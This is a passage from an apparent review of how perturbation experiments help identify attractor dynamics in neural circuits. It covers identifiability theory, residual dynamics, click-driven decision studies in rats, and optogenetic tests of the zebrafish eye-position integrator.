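Tolle and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the data identify the latents "up to permutation, scaling, and shift". Any two versions of the model that predict the same data in every stimulation condition can differ only in the order of the latents and in each latent's unit, sign and zero point. Similarly, two weather stations could list indoor and outdoor temperature in opposite orders, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, but neither could report a mixture of the two temperatures.

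Ruling out mixtures matters because a mixture can hide a connection. In the coupled network of the previous section, x' = 5y and y' = −y. A researcher who used x + 5y and y as the latents would find that x + 5y never changes and y decays, which is the rule of the uncoupled network. The researcher cannot tell from unperturbed activity which pair is right, because they also have to fit the map from latents to neurons and can adjust it to suit either pair.

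A hard intervention on y shows that x + 5y cannot be one of the latents. The intervention does not affect x, but it makes x + 5y jump while leaving it partly dependent on its past. Under the model, a latent must either follow its own dynamics or lose all dependence on its past. To rule out every mixture this way, the experimenter needs, for each pair of latents, a stimulation that affects one but not the other.

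The theorem needs the interventions only to work out how the latents affect one another. Tolle and colleagues first show that unperturbed data alone identify the latents up to an affine map, which can stretch, mix and shift them. No such map can turn two stable states into one, or a line of stable states into a point. So with unlimited data and Gaussian noise, unperturbed recordings would be enough to determine what kind of attractor a circuit has.

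The theorem is compatible with the argument that a leaky network with the right input can match an integrator perfectly, because it assumes that the researcher knows every input except random noise. It also assumes that the recorded neurons fully determine the latent state, so it doesn't cover Qian and colleagues' long chain, where 25 recorded neurons cannot determine the state of 500. The guarantee therefore excludes hidden inputs and hidden stages, which are two of the main reasons for doubting a fitted attractor.

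Interventions also help in practice because stimulation moves the activity away from its usual paths. The theorem relies on noise eventually carrying the activity through the whole state space, which doesn't happen in a recording of realistic length. When Tolle and colleagues simulated a network with two stable states, their model recovered the latent variables at close to chance level without interventions and almost perfectly with about 600 of them. Pulses of varied strength worked better than identical ones.

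It is doubtful that real stimulation counts as a hard intervention. Electrical microstimulation may add to a neuron's activity rather than replace it. A latent is also often a pattern across many neurons, so overwriting it would require controlling all of them. Tolle and colleagues found in simulations that their method partly tolerates softer interventions. They suggest that silencing neurons with light or using the dynamic clamp, which controls the current into a cell in real time, may be close enough to a hard intervention.

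### A point, a line or two wells

Tolle and colleagues tested the method on three simple models of decision-making, each with two latent variables. In the first, activity decays to a single stable state. The second is a line attractor, which adds up evidence perfectly. The third has two stable states, one for each choice. Galgali and colleagues had shown that these mechanisms can produce trajectories that look the same.

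In the last model, the first latent follows x' = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1. It has stable states at about −1.8 and +1.85, with a threshold near −0.05. The simulated stimulation set the latents to values between −3 and 3, so it could put the activity on either side of the threshold. Each model produced 40 training trials of 20 seconds, recorded on ten artificial channels, with a pulse about every 1.3 seconds.

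The linear version of the method recovered the point attractor and the line attractor, but it merged the two wells into one stable state. The nonlinear version recovered all three flow fields. Interventions therefore don't help much if the true mechanism is outside the class of models that the researcher fits.

The same thing happened with the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable description of an excitable neuron in which activity settles into a repeating cycle. The linear version correctly identified which latent each stimulation channel reached, but its activity spiralled into a single point, whereas the nonlinear version recovered the cycle. Tolle and colleagues also compared fitted models with one to four latents and identified the correct number, two.

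These conditions are favourable because all three decision models have just two latents and the stimulation overwrites them exactly. None of the models is a feedforward chain, so the test doesn't show whether the method can avoid the error that Qian and colleagues found.

### Reconstruction and rollout

Researchers often judge a fitted model by its reconstruction accuracy. The model receives the whole recording of a trial, estimates the latents at each moment, and converts them back into neural activity. Reconstruction accuracy is the correlation between this output and the recording. Rollout accuracy measures how well the model generates the rest of the trial from its own dynamical rule when given only the starting state and the stimulation.

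When Tolle and colleagues compared these measures in the network with two wells, reconstruction accuracy stayed close to its maximum even in models that failed to recover the latents. Rollout accuracy was low in those models and rose almost one for one with the accuracy of the latents.

A wrong rule causes little error when the data keep correcting the model's state. Suppose a circuit's activity stays at 1, but the fitted rule makes the model's activity decay with a time constant of one second. If data arrive every tenth of a second, the model's activity is off by only about 10% before the next data point resets it to 1. If the model runs for five seconds without data, its activity falls to 0.007.

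*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concludes that recovering a neuron's hidden states does not guarantee that a model has found the mechanism. It tests models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron that obeys the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard account of how ion channels produce a nerve impulse.

### Predicting stimulation in real brains

The true latents are unknown in real recordings, so the best available test is whether a model predicts responses to stimulation that was not in its training data. Nejatbakhsh and Wang applied their linear model to recordings from a frontal area of the mouse brain during light stimulation, and from the prefrontal cortex of a macaque during electrical microstimulation. In both cases it outperformed an ordinary state-space model.

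Tolle and colleagues compared the linear and nonlinear versions on data from 14 sessions with one macaque, including 685 trials with stimulation and 686 without. The nonlinear version was more accurate in rollouts on the trials with stimulation, but not clearly more accurate on those without. This supports the idea that ordinary activity is a poor test of a model's dynamics, even when the model runs without corrections.

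They also used recordings from inside the brain of one person with epilepsy, in whom doctors had stimulated 50 sites. For a site they left out of training, the correlation between the predicted and actual response was 0.71 with the nonlinear version and 0.37 with the linear one. This is a large difference, but it comes from ten trials at one site, just 3.5 millimetres from the nearest site used in training. The theorem doesn't cover new sites, and a model can predict a response well without having the right attractors.

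### A simulated zebrafish

A model with the wrong mechanism can also produce good rollouts. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish that sees moving stripes and swims to keep up with them. Its visual circuit, based on findings from real fish, has 36 units in three successive groups. The early pretectum receives signals from the eyes and holds them for a while. The late pretectum combines the signals from the two eyes and has no memory or internal feedback. The command neurons set the fish's speed and direction.

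Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve programs that predict the activity of these units. The search scored each program by how well its rollout from the starting activity predicted the next 256 time steps, given the visual input and whether the fish was swimming at each step. On new data from the same visual stimuli, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods.

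The program's mechanism was nevertheless wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit, which amounts to computing the matrix J from the previous section. The late pretectum depends on the early pretectum in the true circuit, but in the program it depended mostly on its own past activity, through feedback that the true circuit lacks.

This resembles the false attractor in Qian and colleagues' chain. Activity in the late pretectum lasts because its input lasts, so its past activity predicts its present activity well. A model fitted only to data in which the input and the region's past activity vary together can perform well by attributing the persistence to the region's own dynamics.

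An impulse test also showed that the program's dynamics were wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues set the activity to its maximum and let it decay, once while the fish was swimming and once while it was at rest. In the true circuit, the early pretectum's activity decays with a time constant of about 500 update steps during swimming and 100 at rest. The program's activity decayed at the wrong rates and oscillated, which the true circuit's does not.

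The researchers then repeated the search, this time giving the language model a list of which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition from the early to the late pretectum. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller than the earlier program's, and its error in the impulse test was more than 5 times smaller. Some of this improvement came from the list itself, which showed that the late pretectum has no internal feedback.

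The faulty program could also be detected without a perturbation. Lueckmann and colleagues had held out one of the four visual stimuli, and the program's predictions were much worse for that stimulus. Like a perturbation, a new stimulus can drive a circuit into unfamiliar states, and it is easier to deliver to an animal. But it only shows that something is wrong, whereas the analysis of connections and the impulse test identified the fault.

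In the zebrafish example, an accuracy score also favoured a false model. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, its activity decayed to rest, and its predictions were worse than those of a naive method that uses the average of recent activity. A researcher who didn't record the input and chose the more accurate model would have rejected the true circuit in favour of a model whose activity persists.

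### Line attractors break when the weights change

The perturbations so far in this section have changed a network's activity, which moves its state to another place in the same flow field. Changing the network's connection weights alters the flow field itself, and almost any change to the weights destroys a line attractor.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two neurons that inhibit each other. Each neuron leaks, receives a constant input of 1, and receives inhibition from the other with strength w. As long as neither neuron's total input falls below zero, the rules are:

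x₁' = −x₁ − w x₂ + 1

x₂' = −x₂ − w x₁ + 1

The difference between the two activities then decays at the rate 1 − w, or grows if w is greater than 1, and their sum returns to its resting value at the rate 1 + w. If w is exactly 1, the difference never changes, and the states with x₁ + x₂ = 1 form a line attractor. The table shows how a stored difference of 0.5 changes if w is 1% too small or too large.

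| Inhibition w | Stable states | Difference after 10 time units | Difference after 300 time units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | One, in the middle | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 1 | A whole line | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | Two, at the ends | 0.55 | 1.00 |

These three mechanisms differ in the long run but behave almost identically over ten time units. With any of the three weights, less than 2% of a push across the line remains after two time units, while a push along the line barely changes in that time. If a neuron's time constant is 100 milliseconds, an experimenter who watched the network for a second after each push would probably classify all three as line attractors.

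Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to explain why so much of a continuous attractor survives a small change in its dynamics. If the attractor is bounded and activity returns to it quickly from every side, a small enough change leaves a nearby set of states with the same shape. Activity still flows quickly to this set, which they call a slow manifold, but then drifts slowly along it. They show that the average error of the memory after a time t is at most t times the speed of the fastest drift.

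They found the same pattern in models of the head-direction circuit, where the continuous attractor is a ring because directions wrap around. In a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, small random changes to the weights broke the ring of stable states into 2 to 12 separate fixed points. The ring remained as a path along which activity drifts between these points.

A real circuit's weights fluctuate constantly, so we shouldn't expect any experiment to find a perfect line attractor. By pushing the activity, we can measure how much faster it returns to the line than it drifts along it. If a displacement along the line lasts for five seconds, that sets a lower limit on the drift's time constant but doesn't show that the drift is zero.

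### Trained networks with the same score

Ságodi and colleagues also trained artificial networks to remember a direction. In one task, a network had to add up turning speeds to track its heading, and in the other it had to remember a target's position on a circle. They trained ten networks of each type and size, and for a detailed comparison on the heading task they kept only those with a normalised squared error below 1%.

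All the solutions found had a slow manifold with the shape the task required, but the flow along it varied. Most networks had a ring of separate stable states, and the number of states varied between networks. In a few, activity circulated slowly and never came to rest.

Networks with different numbers of stable states could perform equally well over the 256 time steps of the training task. When Ságodi and colleagues ran them for much longer, the memories drifted to the nearest stable state. Networks with fewer stable states had larger errors because their memories drifted further.

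A longer run was enough to separate these networks without a push. Pushes would also separate them, but only if the researcher waited past the end of the usual trial. Suppose one network has 4 evenly spaced stable directions and another has 12. The threshold between neighbouring states is 45 degrees from a stable direction in the first network and 15 degrees in the second. After a push of 20 degrees from a stable direction, the first network eventually returns to where it was, and the second settles 30 degrees away. If the drift is slow enough for both to do the task well, both will still be close to 20 degrees from where they started when the usual trial ends.

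Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the activity of these networks during training, which gave it random pushes. A network that doesn't return quickly to its ring would do badly under such noise, so the training favoured attractor-like solutions. Networks trained without noise might be less uniform.

Ságodi and colleagues then argue that any good solution to this kind of memory task must lie close to a continuous attractor. The argument assumes that the remembered value corresponds smoothly and one-to-one to the network's activity, that it drifts only slowly, and that the memory tolerates both noise in the activity and small changes in the dynamics. They note that feedforward solutions fail the first condition, because the activity in a chain keeps changing while the remembered value stays the same. The argument therefore can't rule out a chain in a real circuit.

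*Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* compares monkeys' prefrontal activity with that of networks trained on the same task, in which the better of two choices switches without warning. The monkeys and the networks represented the probability of a switch in similar ways. The paper notes that this similarity is compatible with a line attractor but does not demonstrate one, and suggests fitting a dynamical model to the recordings next. Even if that model contained a line attractor, researchers would still need a perturbation to rule out the kind of error that Qian and colleagues found.

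## Natural fluctuations and sensory pulses used as perturbations

Brain activity strays from its usual path even when researchers don't stimulate the brain directly. It differs slightly between trials with the same stimulus and the same choice, and every sound or flash the animal perceives displaces it a little more. Researchers can treat these deviations as small perturbations and check whether they fade, last or grow, but they can't choose the direction of a deviation and often don't know its source.

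### Subtracting the average

Galgali, Sahani and Mante, in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, used the variation between trials in this way. Their recordings came from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that judged the direction of visual motion and reported it with a saccade (a rapid eye movement) to one of two targets.

The method first groups trials by condition, such as all trials on which the monkey chose the left target. It averages the activity in each group at every moment, then subtracts this average from each single trial. The remainder, called the residual, serves as the displacement d in the earlier equations, but it comes from the brain's own variability rather than from a perturbation by the experimenter.

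Suppose a neuron's average rate across trials is 10 spikes per second at one moment and 14 spikes per second 45 milliseconds later. On one trial the rates are 11 and 14.8, so the residual, or difference from the average, shrinks by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, even though the neuron's activity rose. Subtracting the average cancels any input that is identical on every trial, as it does with a deliberate perturbation.

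Galgali and colleagues then fitted a linear rule to the residuals of the whole population:

r(t+1) = A(t) r(t) + noise

Here r is the list of residuals, and the matrix A(t) can vary over time and between choices. Residuals along an eigenvector of A(t) fade if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, last if it is 1, and grow if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. With time bins of length Δt, an eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of −Δt / ln λ, which is about 200 milliseconds for the fading displacement in the example.

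The matrix can also reveal non-normal amplification. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks activity in one step. If one exceeds 1 while every eigenvalue is below 1, some displacements grow before they fade.

### Why ordinary regression gives the wrong time constant

Estimating A(t) by regressing each bin's residuals on those of the previous bin gives a biased estimate, because spike counts are noisy measurements of the underlying activity. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.9, and measurement noise contributes as much variance as the underlying activity does. Only half the variance in one bin then helps to predict the next, so the regression gives a slope of 0.45. With 45-millisecond bins, the estimated time constant is 56 milliseconds instead of 427, which makes a slow circuit look leaky.

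Galgali and colleagues corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that varies with the true activity but not with the error in measuring it. Earlier residuals can serve as the instrument if measurement noise is independent from one bin to the next.

The correction uses two regressions. The first predicts the current bin's residuals from those of the preceding three bins, which gives an estimate free of the current bin's measurement noise. The second predicts the next bin's residuals from that estimate. In the example, if the underlying activity has a variance of 1 and a single earlier bin serves as the instrument, that bin's covariance is 0.9 with the current bin and 0.81 with the next. Dividing 0.81 by 0.9 gives 0.9, the true eigenvalue.

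In simulated systems with three hidden variables and 20 recorded ones, this procedure recovered the true dynamics, including abrupt switches from slow to fast decay and from normal to non-normal dynamics. Ordinary regression consistently underestimated the eigenvalues. However, if the underlying activity varies too little from trial to trial, the instrument is weak and the procedure's estimates are biased whatever the bin size. In the monkey data, the estimates levelled off once the bins were 45 milliseconds long, which suggests that this bias was small.

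### Decision models with matching averages

Galgali and colleagues simulated three models of a decision: a saddle point, a line attractor and a point attractor. These correspond, in order, to the unstable, integrating and leaky units described earlier. In the saddle-point model, activity moves away from an unstable middle state towards one of the two choices. With suitable inputs, all three models produce similar average trajectories.

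The researchers compared the models by calculating the cosine similarity between their flow fields near the start of a decision. A similarity of 1 means the arrows in the two fields point the same way, and 0 means their directions are unrelated on average.

| Models compared | Flow including the input | Flow estimated from residuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saddle point and line attractor | 0.99 | 0.27 |
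| Saddle point and point attractor | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Line attractor and point attractor | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The input is strong in these models and hides the differences between them.

In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the residual dynamics changed during a trial but were stable throughout. This is evidence against the saddle-point model of that area, because residuals near an unstable state should grow. The result is consistent with both a slightly leaky line attractor and a leaky network that receives a decision from elsewhere.

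Residuals faded faster around the time of the saccade. The average activity rotated strongly at that time, but the residuals showed no sign of local dynamics that could cause the rotation, so Galgali and colleagues suggest that inputs from upstream areas drive it. Most of these results come from pooling sessions, 164 in one monkey and 80 in the other, after aligning their activity patterns. An analysis of one session with 170 units and no alignment gave similar results.

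### When the fluctuations come from elsewhere

Subtracting the trial average removes only input that repeats from trial to trial. If an upstream area's activity fluctuates slowly, the recorded area receives similar input in consecutive time bins, and its residuals seem to last longer than they would under its own dynamics alone.

This effect is easy to calculate when each area has a single activity variable and there is no measurement noise. The slope from one bin to the next in the recorded area is then (a + b)/(1 + ab), where a is the upstream eigenvalue and b is the local eigenvalue. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, which correspond to time constants of 202 and 65 milliseconds with 45-millisecond bins, the slope is 0.93. The apparent time constant is 607 milliseconds, far longer than that of either area.

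Swapping a and b leaves the slope unchanged, so the residuals of a slow area with a fast input would look the same as those of a fast area with a slow input. Galgali and colleagues found this equivalence in their two-area simulations, where rotation in the upstream area also appeared in the residuals of a downstream area that did not generate any itself. A stable area also looked briefly unstable just after a slowly varying input switched on.

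Slow input generally makes residuals seem more persistent than the local dynamics are, so the finding that prefrontal cortex is stable holds up fairly well despite such input. A long time constant would be much weaker evidence for a local memory, because it could come from another area.

The residuals also cover only the directions in which brain activity naturally varies. Galgali and colleagues estimated the dynamics in eight dimensions, which contained 68% of the variance of the average trajectories in one monkey. They couldn't estimate how activity would flow outside those dimensions. Residuals don't show where a circuit's fixed points are either, because subtracting the average removes any steady drift.

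The method does provide a forecast for experiments that push the neurons directly. Mante argues in the abstract of a talk that a complete description of residual dynamics would predict the effects of small, arbitrary causal perturbations. The 2023 work simulates a parietal area and a prefrontal area. In a feedforward version, a push on the parietal area grows and spreads to the prefrontal area, while a push on the prefrontal area fades. In a version with feedback, a push on either area spreads to the other. Activity in the pushed area dips before it grows, because part of the push decays quickly and the rest lies along the unstable direction that the two areas share.

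### Clicks as pushes

Sensory pulses remove some of the uncertainty about where a perturbation comes from. If the experimenter plays clicks at random times, each click is a small perturbation whose onset is known and unrelated to the brain activity just before it. Averaging over thousands of clicks then isolates their effect.

Pagan and colleagues used such pulses to study how rats select relevant information. They adapted a task from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), in which monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of a display and ignored the other. Pagan's rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sounds, each from the left or the right and at a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials the rats had to report which side had played more sounds, and in others which pitch had been more common. The same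 sequence could therefore require opposite choices in different blocks.

An automated procedure trained most of the rats in two to five months. In seven of them, the researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas, the frontal orienting fields and the medial prefrontal cortex. Choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line while the sounds played, and this line pointed in almost the same direction in both contexts.

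Pagan and colleagues assumed that this line was a line attractor, so the lasting effect of a pulse depends on the input i and the selection vector s. A relevant pulse must move the activity further than an irrelevant one. The context can produce this difference by changing the part of the input that lies along the line, the part that lies across it, or the recurrent dynamics and hence s.

The coupled network from earlier, in which y decays and drives x, shows how well a recording can distinguish these possibilities. In the table, x is the position along the line. A relevant pulse always eventually moves x by 0.5, while an irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect. The last three columns give the difference between the responses to the two pulses.

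| What the context changes | Relevant pulse (x, y) | Irrelevant pulse (x, y) | Strength of y's drive to x, relevant / irrelevant | At once | After 1 time unit | Finally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input along the line | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 5 / 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Input across the line | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 5 / 5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent dynamics | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 5 / 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

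An immediate difference suggests that the input along the line has changed. A gradual difference could come from changed recurrent dynamics or changed input, which would produce identical responses along the line at every moment. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these two explanations.

In the toy network, measuring y would be enough to tell the mechanisms apart, but in a rat, a click changes activity in many directions across the line, and only some of those changes eventually move the activity along it. A researcher who found a context-dependent response in one of these directions would still need to know s to tell whether that response affected the choice.

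Even so, the speed of the response revealed differences between individual animals. Rats that performed the task about equally well differed substantially in their neural responses and behaviour. The theory links the two because the effect of a pulse near the end of the trial has little time to settle. If the difference between contexts builds slowly, the last relevant pulses should have less of an advantage over the last irrelevant ones. Across rats, the neural and behavioural signatures were related as predicted.

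Averaging over the animals would have hidden this variety. Comparing the animals with an ordinary trained network would also have been misleading, because Pagan and colleagues found that standard training methods produce only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with the data.

The pulses did not directly test for a line attractor. The calculation with s assumes there is one, and another kind of circuit could also respond gradually to a click.

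### Inferring the flow between clicks

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* and estimated the flow field from the recordings. Rats heard clicks from the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second, then turned towards the side that had played more. The two sides together averaged 40 clicks per second, in ratios from 39:1 on the easiest trials to 26:14 on the hardest. Probes in 12 rats recorded from six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum, typically from hundreds of neurons at once.

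Their method, FINDR, describes the state of the decision with a few latent variables z that follow

z' = F(z, u) + noise

where u is 0 unless a click is playing. The autonomous dynamics are F(z, 0), the flow without a click. The input dynamics are F(z, u) − F(z, 0), the extra movement that a click causes. The random clicks make it possible to estimate the two separately, because the same state sometimes coincides with a left click, sometimes with a right click and often with neither.

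FINDR trains two artificial networks together. One receives all the spikes and clicks from a trial and estimates the path of z. FINDR then predicts each neuron's firing from that path. The other network represents F and has to reproduce each step of the path from only the current state and click. The training penalises both poor predictions of the spikes and disagreement between the two networks. Afterwards, the researchers can run F without neural data, as in a rollout.

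Two latent variables were enough to describe the recordings well. Early in a decision, the clicks dominated and moved the activity along one direction, while the autonomous flow was slow in both dimensions. Later, the autonomous flow dominated and moved the activity in a very different direction, and the clicks had little effect. This change was consistent across rats and sessions.

### Three older hypotheses and a late turn

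Luo and colleagues compared this flow field with three earlier hypotheses about decisions:

- A line attractor adds up the evidence, with a stable state at each end for the two choices. Clicks push the activity along the line.
- Two discrete attractors represent the choices, and a path of slow flow connects them. Clicks push along this path.
- A non-normal line attractor adds up the evidence. Clicks push partly across the line, as in the coupled network.

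All three hypotheses include a line, or something close to one, that activity returns to when displaced sideways. To test them, the researchers built a constrained version of FINDR whose flow field could take only these forms. It had far fewer parameters, which should help it predict new data if one of the hypotheses is right. But the unconstrained version reproduced the average firing patterns significantly better across 27 sessions.

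The non-normal line attractor came closest in one respect, because it also produces curved trajectories, but the timing of the curve counts against it. Its recurrent dynamics act strongly as soon as the activity leaves the line, so the turn comes early. In a representative session, the average trajectories ran almost straight for about 330 milliseconds before they turned.

In the coupled network, a steady input that pushes y at first moves the activity across the line, but the activity is already moving at 45 degrees after 0.18 time constants, or 18 milliseconds if the time constant is 100 milliseconds. To delay this turn to 330 milliseconds with the same connection, y would need a time constant of about 1.8 seconds. A displacement across the line would then outlast the longest stimulus, so over a single trial the network would act more like a plane of slow states than a line attractor. A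 weaker connection would also delay the turn, but the constrained version of FINDR covers networks of this type and still fitted worse.

This is good evidence against the three hypotheses in the form that Luo and colleagues tested, though they compared firing patterns averaged over trials, which can blur events that happen at different times in different trials. It doesn't establish that the unconstrained flow field is the true mechanism, for the same reason as in the simulations with partial recordings. Luo and colleagues showed only that FINDR can separate the older hypotheses in synthetic data from models of those hypotheses.

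### Clicks before and after commitment

Luo and colleagues proposed that the turn marks the moment when the rat commits to a choice. In their simpler model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, and the neurons then represent the decision in a different pattern. The model gave an estimated commitment time on 34.7% of trials. These times varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, which may be why the averaged trajectories curve smoothly.

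The clicks provided a test of this idea, because once the rat has made up its mind, later clicks should no longer affect its choice. Luo and colleagues selected 9,397 trials with enough clicks on both sides of the estimated commitment time and measured how strongly clicks at each moment influenced the choice. The influence fell abruptly to about zero after commitment. The test isn't fully independent, because the model uses both the clicks and the spikes to estimate the commitment time. It is still much more informative than the fitted flow field alone, because clicks after that time could have continued to influence the choice.

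FINDR's autonomous flow is unstable near the starting state, whereas the residual dynamics in macaque prefrontal cortex were stable throughout. Differences in species, brain area or task may explain the discrepancy. Alternatively, residuals at a fixed time may mix trials in which the animal has committed to a choice with trials in which it has not, so a single linear rule averages over two kinds of dynamics.

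"Autonomous" also has a limited meaning here. The clicks are FINDR's only external input, so it attributes any other predictable change in activity to the flow field, including changes caused by signals from areas without a probe. Luo and colleagues suggest that input from the midbrain might trigger the change at commitment. They also displayed the flow field only in regions that at least 50 of 5,000 simulated trajectories had visited, and a strong perturbation could easily move the activity outside those regions.

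The clicks' loss of influence after commitment is similarly ambiguous. A click may still reach the decision circuit, where the recurrent dynamics cancel its effect, or an earlier stage may stop passing it on. Either would leave the choice unchanged. Stimulating the frontal neurons directly would bypass the auditory pathway, so it could show whether the decision circuit itself resists perturbation once the rat has decided.

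## Brief perturbations of the eye-position integrator in fish

Several models reproduce the normal activity of the oculomotor integrator in fish, and researchers have distinguished between them by perturbing the neurons directly. The circuit has one group of neurons on each side of the hindbrain. When the eyes turn right, the neurons on the right fire faster and those on the left fire more slowly. Each neuron starts firing at its own threshold angle, beyond which its firing rate rises linearly with eye angle.

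The firing rates of neurons on the same side tend to fluctuate together, while those on opposite sides tend to fluctuate in opposite directions. This suggests that neurons excite their own side and inhibit the other, which gives the circuit two possible sources of positive feedback. Each side can sustain its activity directly, through its own excitation, and indirectly, by inhibiting the other side and so weakening the inhibition it receives in return. Recordings of normal gaze can't show how much each source contributes.

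### Silencing half of the circuit

In one set of goldfish experiments, brief pulses of current into a single neuron changed its firing only while the pulses lasted. When the experimenters kept a neuron's voltage too low for it to fire, the voltage still stepped up and down with eye position, so the neuron's own spikes weren't needed to keep the signal going. Other neurons were probably supplying the signal, but the experiments don't show which ones.

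In *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator*, Aksay, Olasagasti and colleagues (2007) tested the indirect loop by silencing one side with a drug while they recorded from the other. If mutual inhibition held the memory, silencing the left side would break the loop, and firing on the right should drift at every gaze angle. But it drifted over only half the range of gaze angles.

A neuron's primary rate is the rate at which it fires when the eyes point straight ahead. When the researchers silenced the left side, firing rates on the right drifted upward if they were near or below the primary rate, but higher rates held steady. In a second experiment, the researchers silenced part of one side and recorded from the rest of it. There, firing rates drifted downward if they were near or above the primary rate, but lower rates held steady.

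In both experiments, silencing the neurons mattered mainly at gaze angles where they would have been firing strongly. Aksay and colleagues concluded that each side sustains its own activity and that mutual inhibition coordinates the two. This may not hold in other animals. According to *Different Activation Mechanisms of Excitatory Networks in the Rat Oculomotor Integrators*, damage to the inhibitory connections across the midline greatly shortened the integrator's time constant in monkeys.

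More than one circuit could explain the goldfish results. In *A modeling framework for deriving the structural and functional architecture*, Fisher, Olasagasti and colleagues (2013) fitted a model of 100 neurons, the estimated number in the goldfish circuit, to the normal firing, the responses to injected current and the effects of silencing. The model had 5,100 adjustable connection strengths and background inputs, and two rather different mechanisms fitted the data well.

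In one mechanism, a synapse passes on almost nothing until the neuron driving it fires fast enough. In the other, synapses respond more evenly, but most of the current comes from neurons that start firing only when the eyes have turned far towards their own side. Either way, a weakly firing population has little influence on the rest of the circuit, so silencing it does little harm. The fits did exclude circuits whose synapses saturate strongly, because a neuron with such synapses has a large influence even at low rates.

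Silencing also has a limitation that fitting cannot remove. It only reduces activity, so it shows how the circuit behaves when one population has too little activity, but not when one has too much.

### One line and many flow fields

Gonçalves and colleagues illustrated this gap with a family of models that share the same line attractor. They summarised the circuit by two numbers, X_R and X_L, the total synaptic outputs of the right and left populations. During normal gaze, the two add up to a constant, β, and the eye position is X_R − X_L, with positive values to the right.

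A neuron on the right receives the input

a X_R − c X_L + h

where a is the strength of excitation from its own side, c is the strength of inhibition from the other side, and h is a constant outside input. The neuron's normal firing provides only two measurements, its threshold angle t and the slope s at which its rate rises with eye position. Three unknowns and two measurements leave one free choice, which Gonçalves and colleagues express with a number λ between 0 and 1:

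a = 2λs, c = 2(1 − λ)s, h = s(1 − 2λ)β − st

The neuron receives only inhibition from the other side when λ is 0, and only excitation from its own side when λ is 1. On the line, the input is s times the distance of the eyes from the threshold angle, whatever the value of λ.

Suppose β is 10 and a neuron on the right has s = 1 and t = 0. On the line, its input is the same for every λ, so no recording made there can distinguish between values of λ. When the fish looks right, with X_R at 7 and X_L at 3, the input is 4. If the experimenter then lowers X_L to 2, the input becomes 6 if λ is 0 and 5 if λ is 0.5, but stays at 4 if λ is 1.

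The models also assume that a neuron's synaptic output is either fully on or off, depending on whether its input is above zero. A population's total output then decays with a time constant τ while the neurons that are on renew it:

τ X_R' = −X_R + b × (number of right neurons that are on)

where b is the output of one neuron. If every neuron has the same λ, and the thresholds are evenly spread over the range of gaze, this simplifies to a good approximation:

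τ X_R' = τ X_L' = (1 − λ)(β − X_R − X_L)

Both populations therefore change at the same rate until their sum is back at β, so in state space the activity returns to the line at right angles. The return is fast if the circuit relies on mutual inhibition and slower if it also relies on self-excitation. If λ is 1, the activity doesn't return, because every combination of X_R and X_L is stable.

A push on the left population should then have the same effect wherever the eyes are pointing. If the experimenter lowers X_L by 1, both populations then rise by 0.5, and the eyes end up 1 unit further right. Raising X_L by 1 moves them 1 unit left.

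### Two independent halves

The value of λ can differ between neurons. Gonçalves and colleagues varied it to build their independent-line-attractor model, which reproduces the goldfish silencing results. In this model, the more active population maintains its activity level by self-excitation, and the less active one adjusts until the sum returns to β.

The equations can produce this behaviour if λ is 1 in neurons that switch on only when the eyes turn towards their own side, and 0 in neurons that are already on when the eyes point the other way. The right population can then hold any level above its midpoint when the left population is silenced, but lower levels drift upward, as in the goldfish.

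The model predicts the effects of brief perturbations of the left population. Suppose the fish is looking left, with X_L at 7 and X_R at 3. If an inhibitory pulse lowers X_L to 6, X_L stays there and X_R rises to 4, so the eyes move 2 units right, towards the centre. If an excitatory pulse raises X_L to 8, X_R falls to 2 and the eyes move 2 units further left, away from the centre.

If the fish is looking right, neither pulse should have a lasting effect, because the left population is then the weaker one and returns to its old level.

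### Inhibition below the line

To test these predictions, Gonçalves and colleagues fixed 5- to 8-day-old zebrafish larvae in a gel with their eyes free to move. They placed an optical fibre 50 micrometres wide above one side of the hindbrain, which lit a column of tissue about 10 to 15 cells across. In one group of fish, the neurons carried halorhodopsin, a protein that makes them less active in the light. In the other, they carried channelrhodopsin, which makes them fire in the light.

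A computer tracked the eyes and usually delivered a light pulse one second after a saccade. Every third saccade had no pulse and served as a control, because the eyes of these larvae drift slowly towards the centre even without stimulation. The researchers measured how far the eyes had moved one second after each pulse. They discarded trials in which the light triggered a saccade, and they pooled trials from both sides, treating all stimulation as if it had been on the left.

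In 24 recordings, the 200-millisecond inhibitory pulses moved the eyes strongly to the right when the fish had been looking left, and the movement was larger when the eyes had been further from the centre or the light was brighter. When the fish had been looking right, the eyes barely moved. The independent-line-attractor model predicts this.

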